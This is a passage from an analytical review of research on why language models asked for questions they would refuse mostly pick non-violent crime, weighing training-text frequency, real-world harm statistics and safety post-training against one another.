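Here $P(w)$ is the token's overall frequency, $L_c(w)$ is what the context contributes, and $\lambda$ is the weight on frequency. When $\lambda$ is 1, a token that is 100 times as common as another starts with a 100-to-1 advantage. At 0.2 the advantage is only 2.5 to 1, and at 0 there is none.

Liu and colleagues tracked $\lambda$ in Llama models through 200 Wikipedia passages and found that it started high and fell quickly as the text went on. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, $\lambda$ stayed high. When they spliced two articles together, it jumped at the join and then fell again, so the drop depends on how much the text reveals, not on its length. Larger models generally had lower values. In Llama-3.1-70B, $\lambda$ became negative, which means being common counted slightly against a token.

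These measurements cover tokens, and the most frequent tokens are commas and articles, not words for crimes. Liu and colleagues also used one public collection of text, the Pile, as a proxy for every model's training data. Still, the results make it unlikely that a large assistant simply reproduces raw frequencies just after processing a long and specific instruction. Liu and colleagues speculate that models also have defaults for narrower types of token, which they use when the type is clear but the particular token isn't. If topics work similarly, a model that has to write a refused question would fall back on the usual mix of topics among refused questions, so its choice would again follow conditional frequency.

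### Harmful text on the web

Even raw frequency is hard to measure, because a page about suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a team at Microsoft used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web, and the other two are cleaned-up datasets that developers use for pretraining. The team gave GPT-4o guidelines and a few worked examples and had it reason step by step about each page.

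For each of five kinds of harm, a page could be safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses the harm neutrally, as a news report, a guide to addiction recovery or an explanation of ethical hacking does. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps someone commit it, as a guide to buying drugs on the dark web does.

| | Common Crawl, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, toxic | C4, topical | FineWeb, toxic | FineWeb, topical | Precision on toxic pages | Recall on toxic pages |
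|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
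| Any of the five | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The percentages are shares of all pages, and a page can count under several harms. Illegal activities make up 0.82% of Common Crawl, and ideological harm, which includes misinformation and conspiracy theories, makes up 0.24%. C4 and FineWeb contain much less sexual material than Common Crawl because their makers filtered out pages with sexual and hateful keywords. Both datasets contain more topical pages, partly because they keep more news, health and legal text and fewer shopping sites.

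The last two columns show how well the labeling worked on 491 pages that two specialists had also labeled by hand. Precision is the fraction of flagged pages that were flagged correctly, and recall is the fraction of pages that should have been flagged and were. The labels for sexual content are good and those for self-inflicted harm are shaky, though the test included only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm and 21 on illegal activities. Many of the mistakes on hate and violence came from pages that merely report an incident. The team also chose test pages with a high share of harmful content. Ordinary web pages include many more harmless pages that the classifier could flag by mistake, so its precision on the full 3 million is probably lower.

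Sexual content is still the most common harm topic in Common Crawl after a crude correction for these errors, which multiplies each topic's share by precision and divides it by recall. Sexual content stays at about 2.2% and illegal activities at 0.8%, while self-inflicted harm falls from 0.9% to about 0.6%.

The five categories poorly match the 14 topics in *Involuntary Jailbreak*. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on safer text and used a list of categories that matches all 14. They wrote roughly 50 phrases for each category, such as "money laundering" for non-violent crime, and counted how often the phrases occur per million tokens of their training text. They published the frequencies as bar charts, without a table of values.

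Counting phrases is also a much cruder measure than labeling pages. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", but also "give up" and "do it yourself", which are mostly harmless. The privacy list includes "home address" and "credit card number", which appear on ordinary checkout pages. "Counterfeit goods" is on the lists for both non-violent crime and intellectual property. The counts do fall in text that the team's safety classifier rated as safer, so they track harm to some extent. But differences between categories mostly reflect which phrases are on each list, and a single everyday expression could determine which category has the higher count.

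### Corpus shares and chosen topics

When Guo and colleagues let models choose the topic, every model chose non-violent crime most often. Models that simply repeated the proportions of harmful text on the web would have chosen sexual content most often, because it is on 54% of the toxic pages in Common Crawl and is 2.7 times as common there as illegal activities.

This is weaker evidence against raw frequency than it looks, because few developers train on unfiltered Common Crawl. In C4, illegal activities are the most common kind of toxic page, and in FineWeb they tie with sexual content. A developer who removed pornography and little else would have a corpus in which crime is more common than sexual content, as it is in the models' choices.

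Self-inflicted harm is a better test. It is the most common kind of toxic page in FineWeb, and illegal activities are less than twice as common in all three datasets. Yet only one of GPT-4.1's 853 unsafe outputs was about self-harm. Non-violent crime was the most common of the 14 topics, so it must account for at least a fourteenth of the total, or 61 outputs. Some self-harm answers would have been refused by GPT-4.1 or missed by the classifier. If we correct for these at the rate Guo and colleagues observed when they named the topic, GPT-4.1 still chose non-violent crime at least 40 times as often as self-harm. The real ratio is surely higher, since non-violent crime led by a wide margin.

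Filtering seems unlikely to explain this. Several leading developers say they remove harmful text before pretraining, although O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that none gives precise details of what it removed or how much. To turn the web's proportions into 40 to 1, a filter would have to delete well over 90% of the pages on self-harm and leave those on crime alone. It's hard to see why a developer would do that, particularly as a model needs some of those pages to respond well to someone in distress.

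Counting topical pages as well as toxic ones doesn't make the frequencies match the models' choices. Perhaps both kinds of page should count, since a model could learn about fraud from news reports and bank warnings as easily as from a fraudster's manual. Together, toxic and topical pages about illegal activities make up 1.4% of Common Crawl, 1.9% of C4 and 3.3% of FineWeb, compared with 1.3%, 1.1% and 2.9% for self-inflicted harm. The ratio is never more than about 1.7 to 1. By this count, hate and violence is the largest category in both cleaned datasets, but neither violent crime nor hate was any model's top choice.

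The mismatched categories leave more room for doubt. "Illegal activities" may not cover everything Llama Guard 4 files under non-violent crime, and the Microsoft team's scheme has no separate category for weapons, so these figures can't explain why weapons came second. The shares also count pages, while a model trains on tokens, and a long forum thread has many more tokens than a short advertisement. But such errors would have to be very large to produce a ratio of 40 to 1.

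The same study includes an experiment with base models that comes closer to topic choice. The team took 10,376 passages from the labeled pages, gave the first part of each to six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, and labeled what the models wrote next. When the opening was entirely safe, 2.5% of continuations were toxic for self-inflicted harm, 2.0% for illegal activities, 1.8% for ideological harm, 1.4% for sexual content, and 1.0% for hate and violence. This order is close to the order of the same categories among toxic pages in FineWeb. With only five categories, the resemblance could be chance. The openings were also not neutral, because the team split each passage at the point most likely to lead to something toxic.

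Even so, these models drifted into self-harm slightly more often than into crime, whereas GPT-4.1 almost never chose self-harm. The model, training stage and prompt all differ between the two results, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible. It does suggest that self-harm isn't already rare when a base model continues ordinary web text.

Conditional frequency is still a possible explanation. For a model trained on Common Crawl to produce illegal activities ten times as often as sexual content, the second ratio in Bayes' rule would have to be about 27, because the first is 0.37. That is plausible. The Microsoft team found that most of the sexual material in Common Crawl is explicit pornography. Pornographic pages seldom take the form of a question that somebody declines to answer, while pages about hacking or drugs do so more often.

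Conditional frequency can explain too much. The exact instruction that Guo and colleagues used presumably appeared nowhere in the training text, so the model has to generalize from similar texts, and one can always find a class of similar texts with the right proportions after seeing the result. Testing the claim would require choosing the class first and then counting its topics. Reasonable candidates are articles about what chatbots refuse to answer, companies' lists of prohibited uses, and dialogues in which an assistant declines a request. None of the studies discussed here counted the topics in any of these.

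Synthetic pretraining data can change how often a topic appears among refused requests while hardly changing how often it appears overall. For example, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite the most harmful pages of FineWeb as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a user's request. Their instructions named eight kinds of request: harassment or discrimination, malware or hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud or deception, disinformation, sexual content, and privacy. Three of these (hacking, economic harm and fraud) are mostly non-violent crime. Self-harm is included only to the extent that "physical harm" covers it, and elections only under disinformation. A model pretrained on these dialogues would learn that refused requests are often about fraud and hacking, which would reflect the wording of the instructions as well as the content of the web. There is no evidence that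 the models Guo and colleagues tested had such dialogues in their pretraining text.

### Where frequency predicts behavior and where it doesn't

Frequency in the training text matters a great deal for factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They fitted a simple linear map for each relation from a model's internal representation of the subject (France) to its representation of the answer (Paris). They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the success of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in training. The maps worked almost perfectly once the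 pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

Merullo and colleagues also did the reverse, estimating from a model's representations how often a term had appeared in its training text. They fitted the estimator on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, an older open model with different training data, treating that data as unknown. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true frequency for 65% of terms, compared with 42% for an estimator that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the success rate was only 49%, against 41% for guessing the average.

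A method like this would be useful because most of the models that Guo and colleagues tested have undisclosed training data. It requires access to a model's weights, which rules out GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 but not DeepSeek R1. Precision is a bigger obstacle. Illegal activities and sexual content differ in frequency by less than a factor of three in Common Crawl, so an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten can't show which is more common. Individual estimates can be much worse. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry. The method also works on facts with a subject and an answer, so someone would first have to adapt it to harm topics.

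Frequency has no such effect on how well models handle grammar. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested whether three early models preferred correct sentences ("The cat walks") to incorrect ones ("The cat walk"), using several hundred nouns in ten types of sentence. The models handled some nouns consistently better than others, but a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation, even though the most common nouns were more than 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Models seem to learn how a noun behaves from a handful of examples and gain little from more.

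Choosing a topic differs from getting a verb ending right, because the loss function ties choices to frequency much more directly than it ties grammar to frequency. The null result also matters because it shows that models can agree closely on something frequency doesn't explain. Yu and colleagues found that different models tended to do well on the same nouns, in 24 of 30 comparisons, and concluded that something in the training text other than frequency must be responsible. Models from different developers also make similar choices of harm topic, but that agreement alone doesn't show that their choices reflect how common each topic is on the web.

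### Experiments that change the training text

The most direct way to test whether frequency matters is to change it. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, using either non-toxic or toxic ones, and then had it generate text without a prompt. Before this training, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 was 0.33. It fell to 0.09 with the non-toxic documents and rose to 0.93 with the toxic ones. If the passages are independent draws, these figures correspond to about 1.6%, 0.4% and 10% of single passages being toxic.

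When the input is empty, a model's pretraining text has a large effect on how much toxic text it writes. A prompt can override much of this effect. The Wikipedia-style model lost most of its advantage when it was given harmless sentence openings from the web to continue. Its chance of writing at least one toxic passage in 25 was then 0.44, not much below GPT-2's 0.48 or GPT-3's 0.50. This fits the idea that a model follows the frequencies appropriate to its context.

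Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text more carefully in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, which served as clean text, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They raised the share of 4chan text from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step. Models trained with more 4chan text produced more toxic output.

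Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations during generation. This partly reversed the order, with models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text becoming less toxic than the model trained on none. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained on none.

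This result makes it harder to infer an assistant's choice of topics directly from their frequency in pretraining text. Frequency predicted how toxic the base models were, but not how toxic they were after activation steering, and the assistants in *Involuntary Jailbreak* have been through much further training. A topic that is common in pretraining text could even end up rarer in an assistant's output, if familiarity makes it easier to suppress. This is speculative, because Li and colleagues studied toxicity as a whole, and developers don't usually train assistants with activation steering.

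Maini and colleagues also found that removing harmful text can backfire. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus and gave each the usual instruction and safety training. They then trained each model a little further on harmless math problems, which tends to erode safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

The model trained on the unfiltered corpus complied with 38.8% of them, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on the safest pages. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no exposure to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they restored the milder harmful pages, rewritten to explain the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues made from the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

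In this experiment, how a harmful subject appeared in the text mattered more than how often it appeared. But the researchers supplied every request, so the compliance rates don't measure topic choice. The rates also combine all kinds of harm, so an intervention could halve compliance without changing the proportions among topics.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to changing the frequency of a single topic. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms on a list of technical vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on virology and related subjects, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also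 had the models judge each possible answer separately. In this harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models lost little knowledge of other subjects. Even 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers, about 300 million tokens, didn't bring them up to the unfiltered model's level.

Removing a topic from pretraining text can therefore remove much of what a model knows about it. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor the other three teams measured which topics models choose freely, so their results don't show whether the model would also choose the topic less often. The filter targeted technical documents, and a model can name bioweapons as an example of a forbidden subject without knowing any virology, if enough news stories and usage policies mention them. The filter probably removed some of those too, since two listed terms were enough to remove a document.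 The filtered and unfiltered models are public, so anyone can compare their choices, but O'Brien and colleagues gave them no formal instruction tuning, so a request written for an assistant may not work on them.

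## Does the choice follow harm as it occurs in the world?

The last explanation Guo and colleagues suggested was that models' choices represent "the actual real-world unsafe material". Most crime is non-violent, and so is most of the crime the models wrote about, so this explanation seems plausible. But the phrase is vague and could mean how often people commit harmful acts, how much harmful material circulates, or what people ask AI systems for.

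### What to count

Official statistics are a poor measure of the models' leading topic, non-violent crime. Llama Guard 4's definition of the category, reprinted in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), covers financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. These are hard to add up because a burglary victim may call the police, while a drug sale usually comes to light only if the police look for it. Phishing is also hard to count, since a million emails could be one crime or a million.

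Deaths are easier to count than other harms. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) uses official US figures for 2023. That year, suicide was among the twelve leading causes of death, homicide was not, and terrorism killed 16 people. These figures leave out harms that don't kill, including nearly all fraud.

The best numbers for harmful material in circulation are the Microsoft team's web-page counts. Sexual content, not crime, was the most common harm on the unfiltered web. Explaining the choice by what circulates is very close to explaining it by pretraining, because most training text comes from the same web. The two explanations differ only on material that developers filter out or crawlers can't collect, such as private messages.

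How often people ask AI systems about a harm is another separate measure. Someone who steals a bicycle doesn't need a chatbot, so theft could make up most recorded crime and hardly appear among requests. Someone could count harmful requests by sorting the unsafe ones in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, into the same 14 topics. The count would miss some harmful uses, since a fraudster may only need a polite email in good English, which no classifier would flag. AI developers also publish misuse reports, but these cover only cases they detected and chose to make public.

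### From events to text to models

None of these quantities affects a model directly. Burglaries, for example, can influence it only if people write about them or if they affect what someone puts in the training data. The real-world explanation therefore describes an earlier step in the process that the pretraining explanation describes, rather than competing with it. Events influence what text exists, and the model learns from that text.

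The real world adds something to the explanation only if topic shares follow it more closely than text frequency alone would predict. One could test this by fitting

$$\log \text{share}(k) = \alpha + \beta \log T_k + \gamma \log W_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $T_k$ is how often topic $k$ appears in the relevant text, $W_k$ is how often the harm occurs, and $\varepsilon_k$ is whatever the other two leave unexplained. If $\gamma$ is zero, the world matters only through text.

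A positive $\gamma$ would be weak evidence, though, because nobody can measure $T_k$ well. Suppose that the shares follow text frequency exactly, that the logarithms of text frequency and real-world harm have a correlation of 0.6, and that the error in the text counts has half the variance of the true values. With all variables in standard units, the regression would on average give text a coefficient of 0.69 and real-world harm a coefficient of 0.26, even though real-world harm has no separate effect. Its coefficient is positive because it carries information about the true text frequency that the noisy counts have lost. With only 14 topics, the estimates would also be very uncertain.

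The world could influence a model by one route other than web text. Developers can see what their users ask for and write refusal examples about the most common harmful requests. Topic shares might then follow real requests even if those requests were rare on the web. This would happen through safety training, so it is a version of the post-training explanation.

### How writing distorts frequency

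The distinction between world and text matters because people write about things far out of proportion to how often they happen. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) found that "murdered" appears 2.8 million times in about a trillion words of web text, while "breathed" appears 0.7 million times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

They give two main reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. People leave out what their readers already know or can infer, such as that a pencil was yellow. People also write about what interests them, whether or not it is common. The distortion varies with the kind of writing, since sports pages and business papers overrepresent different things.

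Gordon and Van Durme's crash figures are especially useful here because they include counts of actual crashes. The last column below divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions also cover other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide. Even so, a plane crash gets roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Plane crashes rank last in the real counts but second in the text. Car crashes rank first in both, so knowing only that a model writes mostly about car crashes doesn't show which ranking its choice reflects.

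News coverage of death is similarly skewed. Our World in Data took 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023 and compared their shares of deaths with their shares of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The ratio for terrorism was over 18,000, which implies that terrorism received about 12% of the paper's coverage of the 15 causes.

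The three outlets had very similar priorities despite their different politics. The death figures can't explain this agreement, because they differ greatly from the coverage. Models from different developers could likewise all favor the same harm topics without reflecting how common those harms are.

News is only a small part of a model's training data, and medical websites presumably cover heart disease much more than news does. The bias in the whole training corpus is therefore likely to be milder than in these three outlets, but nobody has measured it for the 14 harm topics.

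### Do models correct the distortion?

A model might in principle infer how common things are from indirect evidence in text. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, though hardly anyone states that directly.

Early models' choices followed real-world harm only in part. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used US statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these frequencies with counts from web text and with the scores that three models gave to words completing phrases such as "The person is". The models were further from the real frequencies than the text was, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the text counts. They did better than the text on some everyday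 actions, such as eating, but exaggerated rare events, such as dying, even more.

The errors seemed to depend on each model's training text. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often newsworthy events such as murder and arrest happen. The exact scores may not be reliable, because "The person is breathing" is an odd sentence in any context.

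Later work on colors is more favorable to models. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the color judgments of small models were closer to biased text than to human perception. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. Books mention "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", and for objects with one typical color, choosing the color that appears most often beside the object's name gave the right answer 44% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model, given five worked examples, was right 82% of the time. Its answers also correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.60) than with the book counts (0.53).

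So a large model can learn facts about the world that simple text counts get wrong. It still learns them from text, perhaps from longer passages that counts of two- and three-word phrases miss. The prompts were also about a fact in the world, the color of most bananas, whereas a request for questions that a chatbot would refuse isn't about which harms are common. A model could therefore have learned accurate crime figures and not use them when it picks a topic.

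Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts* why a model that used real-world rates of harm might still not reproduce them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates an unbiased record of its tosses should write "heads" 60% of the time, but a model trained to give the best prediction should write it every time, because that guess is right most often. Pretraining pushes a model toward the first behavior, and training on rewarded answers pushes it toward the second. If 80% of offenses were non-violent, a model with the second behavior could write about non-violent crime in every reply. We can therefore learn little from the size of that topic's lead about whether the model is following the world, the text or something else.

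### A comparison with real jobs

No study has compared models' choice of harm topics with crime statistics. The closest completed comparison is about jobs. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete 396,000 sentences that began with phrases such as "The woman works as a". Some openings also mentioned the person's ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics, and others used a first name instead. The team used a program to extract the job titles, then matched 44 of the 50 most frequent titles to 2019 US labor statistics for comparison.

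For a given job, GPT-2's split between men and women was fairly realistic. Its ranking of jobs by share of women had a Kendall correlation of 0.628 with the real ranking, so about 81% of pairs of jobs were in the right order (ignoring ties). The model even understated how segregated jobs are, overestimating the share of women by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may come from reporting bias, as people are more likely to write about a male nurse if they find it unusual for a man to do that job.

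The mix of jobs was much less realistic. The five most common jobs made up 41% of GPT-2's answers for women, compared with 17% for the top five in the labor statistics. GPT-2 made 14% of women waitresses and 11% nurses, though only about 4% of working women in the US are nurses. For men, the top five made up 24% of answers and 14% of real jobs. (The paper's text gives 10%, but the jobs in its table add up to 14%.)

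The study's second result is the relevant one here, because choosing a harm topic is like choosing a job. The first result is more like asking who the victims are after the model has already chosen fraud. People who cite the study as evidence that language models mirror society usually mean the first result, which doesn't apply to the choice of topic.

Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk, which they calculate would require more than 70 monks at every Buddhist center in the US. They point out that a writer who calls someone a Buddhist usually has a reason to mention it. When the prompt gave only a first name, the answers were closer to those for an unspecified man or woman. A request that mentions refusal could similarly lead a model to the harms that people mention when they write about refusal, however common those harms are elsewhere.

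The study by Kirk and colleagues is a limited guide to topic choice. GPT-2 is a small base model and was completing an ordinary sentence, whereas Guo and colleagues tested assistants following a long instruction. Kirk and colleagues also didn't count how often each job appears in GPT-2's training text, so the realistic gender splits could reflect text that happens to be accurate on this point, and the study can't show that the world had any effect beyond that text.

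Newer models seem to choose from an even narrower range. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B described 44% of men as software engineers and 42% as teachers, so two jobs made up 86% of its answers for men. The prompts were different from those given to GPT-2.

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, instead named one of 41 occupations and had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent a worker, collecting over 1.5 million profiles. The models mostly gave every worker in an occupation the same gender, whereas GPT-2 had produced realistic splits. Compared with US labor statistics, they underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17. The models would not produce that racial shift by copying the labor market or simply exaggerating its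 majorities.

### The match with crime figures

Models choose non-violent crime most often, and non-violent offenses far outnumber violent ones. Nearly every explanation predicts this match, though. The category is broad, people write a great deal about fraud, drugs and hacking, and safety datasets probably cover them too. If non-violent crime had a 95% chance of coming first under the real-world explanation and an 80% chance under the pretraining explanation, seeing it come first would multiply the odds in favor of the real-world explanation by only 1.19.

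The models choose non-violent crime more often than violent crime, which fits police records better than news coverage, since the news strongly favors violence. But they could also have learned this preference from web pages that promote a harm or help someone commit it. In the Microsoft team's counts, pages of this kind about illegal activities outnumber those about hate and violence by between two and four to one. Among neutral pages, those about hate and violence are more common, as one would expect from news reports.

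Refusals could add slightly to the gap. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* found that models helped more readily with non-violent illegal requests than with violent ones. Across its four comparisons, the confidence intervals for the difference range from about 2 to 20 percentage points. A difference of this size would inflate the count for non-violent crime, but by far too little to explain its lead.

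The low count for self-harm fits crime and death statistics better than it fits the content of web pages. GPT-4.1 chose non-violent crime at least 40 times as often as self-harm, a far larger ratio than on the web. Thefts and frauds surely outnumber suicides by far more than 40 to 1. This is the best evidence for the real-world explanation, although counting non-fatal self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, would narrow the ratio.

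The explanation fails for weapons. Indiscriminate weapons were the models' second most common topic, while GPT-4.1 almost never chose self-harm. Yet suicide is a leading cause of death in the US, while terrorism with any kind of weapon killed 16 people there in 2023. A model that followed the frequency of harmful acts would write about self-harm far more often than about bombs and nerve agents. People write a lot about these weapons, as they do about plane crashes, though both are very rare.

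Counting the world's harms by severity would move weapons up the list, since a single nuclear or biological attack could kill millions. But it would also move phishing and burglary down, and the explanation would lose the match with non-violent crime that made it attractive.

Requests to AI systems might still explain both results. Fraudsters have practical uses for a chatbot, and curious people may well ask it about bombs to see whether it will refuse. Developers who saw many requests of both kinds would have good reason to include them in refusal training.

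## Does the choice come from safety training and other post-training?

Guo and colleagues asked models for questions that a model would refuse. To answer, a model has to draw on what it learned about refusals, which it learned mostly in post-training. Its choice of topic may therefore depend more on its safety data than on web text or real-world crime.

Safety data could push the choice in either of two opposite directions. A model might write the kinds of question that most often came before a refusal in its training (reproduction), or the training might make it avoid those topics (suppression). A simple formula covers both:

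$$c_k \;\propto\; b_k\, n_k^{\,\theta}$$

Here $c_k$ is the chance that the model chooses topic $k$, $b_k$ is the chance that its base model would, and $n_k$ is the number of safety examples on the topic. A positive $\theta$ means reproduction, a negative $\theta$ means suppression, and a $\theta$ of zero means the safety data have no effect. Suppose the data contain 4,000 examples about fraud and 100 about elections. Training then multiplies the odds of fraud over elections by 40 if $\theta$ is 1, and divides them by 40 if $\theta$ is −1.

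### Do models remember the questions in their training data?

To reproduce the topics in its safety data, a model must learn from the questions as well as the refusals. It may not, because developers often compute the training loss only on the response.

Models seem to learn the questions anyway. The *Magpie* team generated 4 million requests from two Llama 3 models by supplying only the markers that open a user's turn. In one resulting dataset, more than half of the requests were for information, and most of the rest were about creative writing, advice, planning and math, much like the requests of real users. *Magpie* reports that the method works even on models whose developers left the user's words out of the loss, and suggests that models implicitly retain the mix of requests in their training data. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's post-training data, so the team couldn't compare it with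 the generated requests.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, made that comparison with OLMo 2, whose 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples are public. They sampled texts from the 13-billion-parameter model and used embeddings to find the training example closest in meaning to each one. The average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.892 when the input contained the markers for a user's turn and 0.857 when it contained only the marker for the start of a text.

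That difference is small. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because almost any ordinary question will have a close match among 939,000 examples, and the comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the data. The individual matches are more convincing. In one, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice algebra problem with the same equation and correct answer as a training example, and changed only the wrong options.

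Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the model Open-Reasoner-Zero, although it rewards answers and doesn't directly teach a model to write questions. The probability of some training questions, which were math problems, rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why. Refusals may teach topics more directly, since they often repeat the subject of the request. A model trained to write "I can't help with making a weapon" is learning to write about weapons.

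None of this shows that models reproduce their safety data specifically. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of *Magpie*'s data as potentially harmful, so refused questions rarely come up when a model writes a user's request without being given a topic. These questions may be rare because safety examples are a small part of post-training. In the Olmo 3 recipe, for instance, the CoCoNot dataset supplies about 0.5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. A request that mentions refusal could make those examples much more relevant.

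Barbero and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 memorized some examples much better than others. It was more likely to have memorized an example if similar ones appeared earlier in training or if the post-training data contained many versions of it. If this holds for safety data, a model will reproduce stock questions, such as how to build a bomb, more often than their share of the data would suggest. Such questions probably appear in many safety datasets and also in articles about chatbots.

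### What models write about after a neutral opening

Post-training might shape a model's choice of topic even when nothing in the prompt mentions refusal. Kwon and Zou collected relevant texts using neutral openings and no chat template, and had GPT-OSS-120B label the subjects. On a sample of the texts, two other models gave the same label 72% to 75% of the time, and the most common subjects were largely the same whichever model did the labeling.

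| Model family | Texts about programming or mathematics | Texts about religion | Programming texts at an advanced or expert level | Repetitive texts with polite phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% | 26.9% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% | 14.6% |

Qwen also often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this reflects its training data. The differences between families didn't depend much on which openings the two researchers used, as long as the mix of styles stayed the same.

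These preferences could come from pretraining or post-training, since none of the 16 models is a base model. The last column of the table suggests that post-training still affects the output when the template is removed. About 7% of all the texts broke down into endless repetition, and in three of the four families the repeated passages often included phrases typical of an assistant, such as "let me know" and "feel free to".

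GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou say that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on tests of legal knowledge. It can write about law but hardly ever chooses to, just as GPT-4.1 can write about self-harm but hardly ever does. OpenAI probably didn't train GPT-OSS to avoid law, and a topic can be rare because the model favors other topics.

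With the template restored, the models often just asked what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou also asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, with and without the template. With it, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver, while without it they also used a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

The contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because Kwon and Zou judged it from a two-dimensional plot of the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put a nearly identical request to 15 assistants and had a model label all 750 answers. River appeared in 80.5% of them, but less common metaphors also appeared, including currency (4.1%) and shadow (0.9%). Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so the effect of the template may differ for other subjects.

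### Why do models from different developers agree?

Model families wrote about different topics after a neutral opening, but the models that Guo and colleagues tested mostly chose the same harms. Their choices might match because the models learned from similar web text, because they received the same request, or because their developers trained them to refuse the same things.

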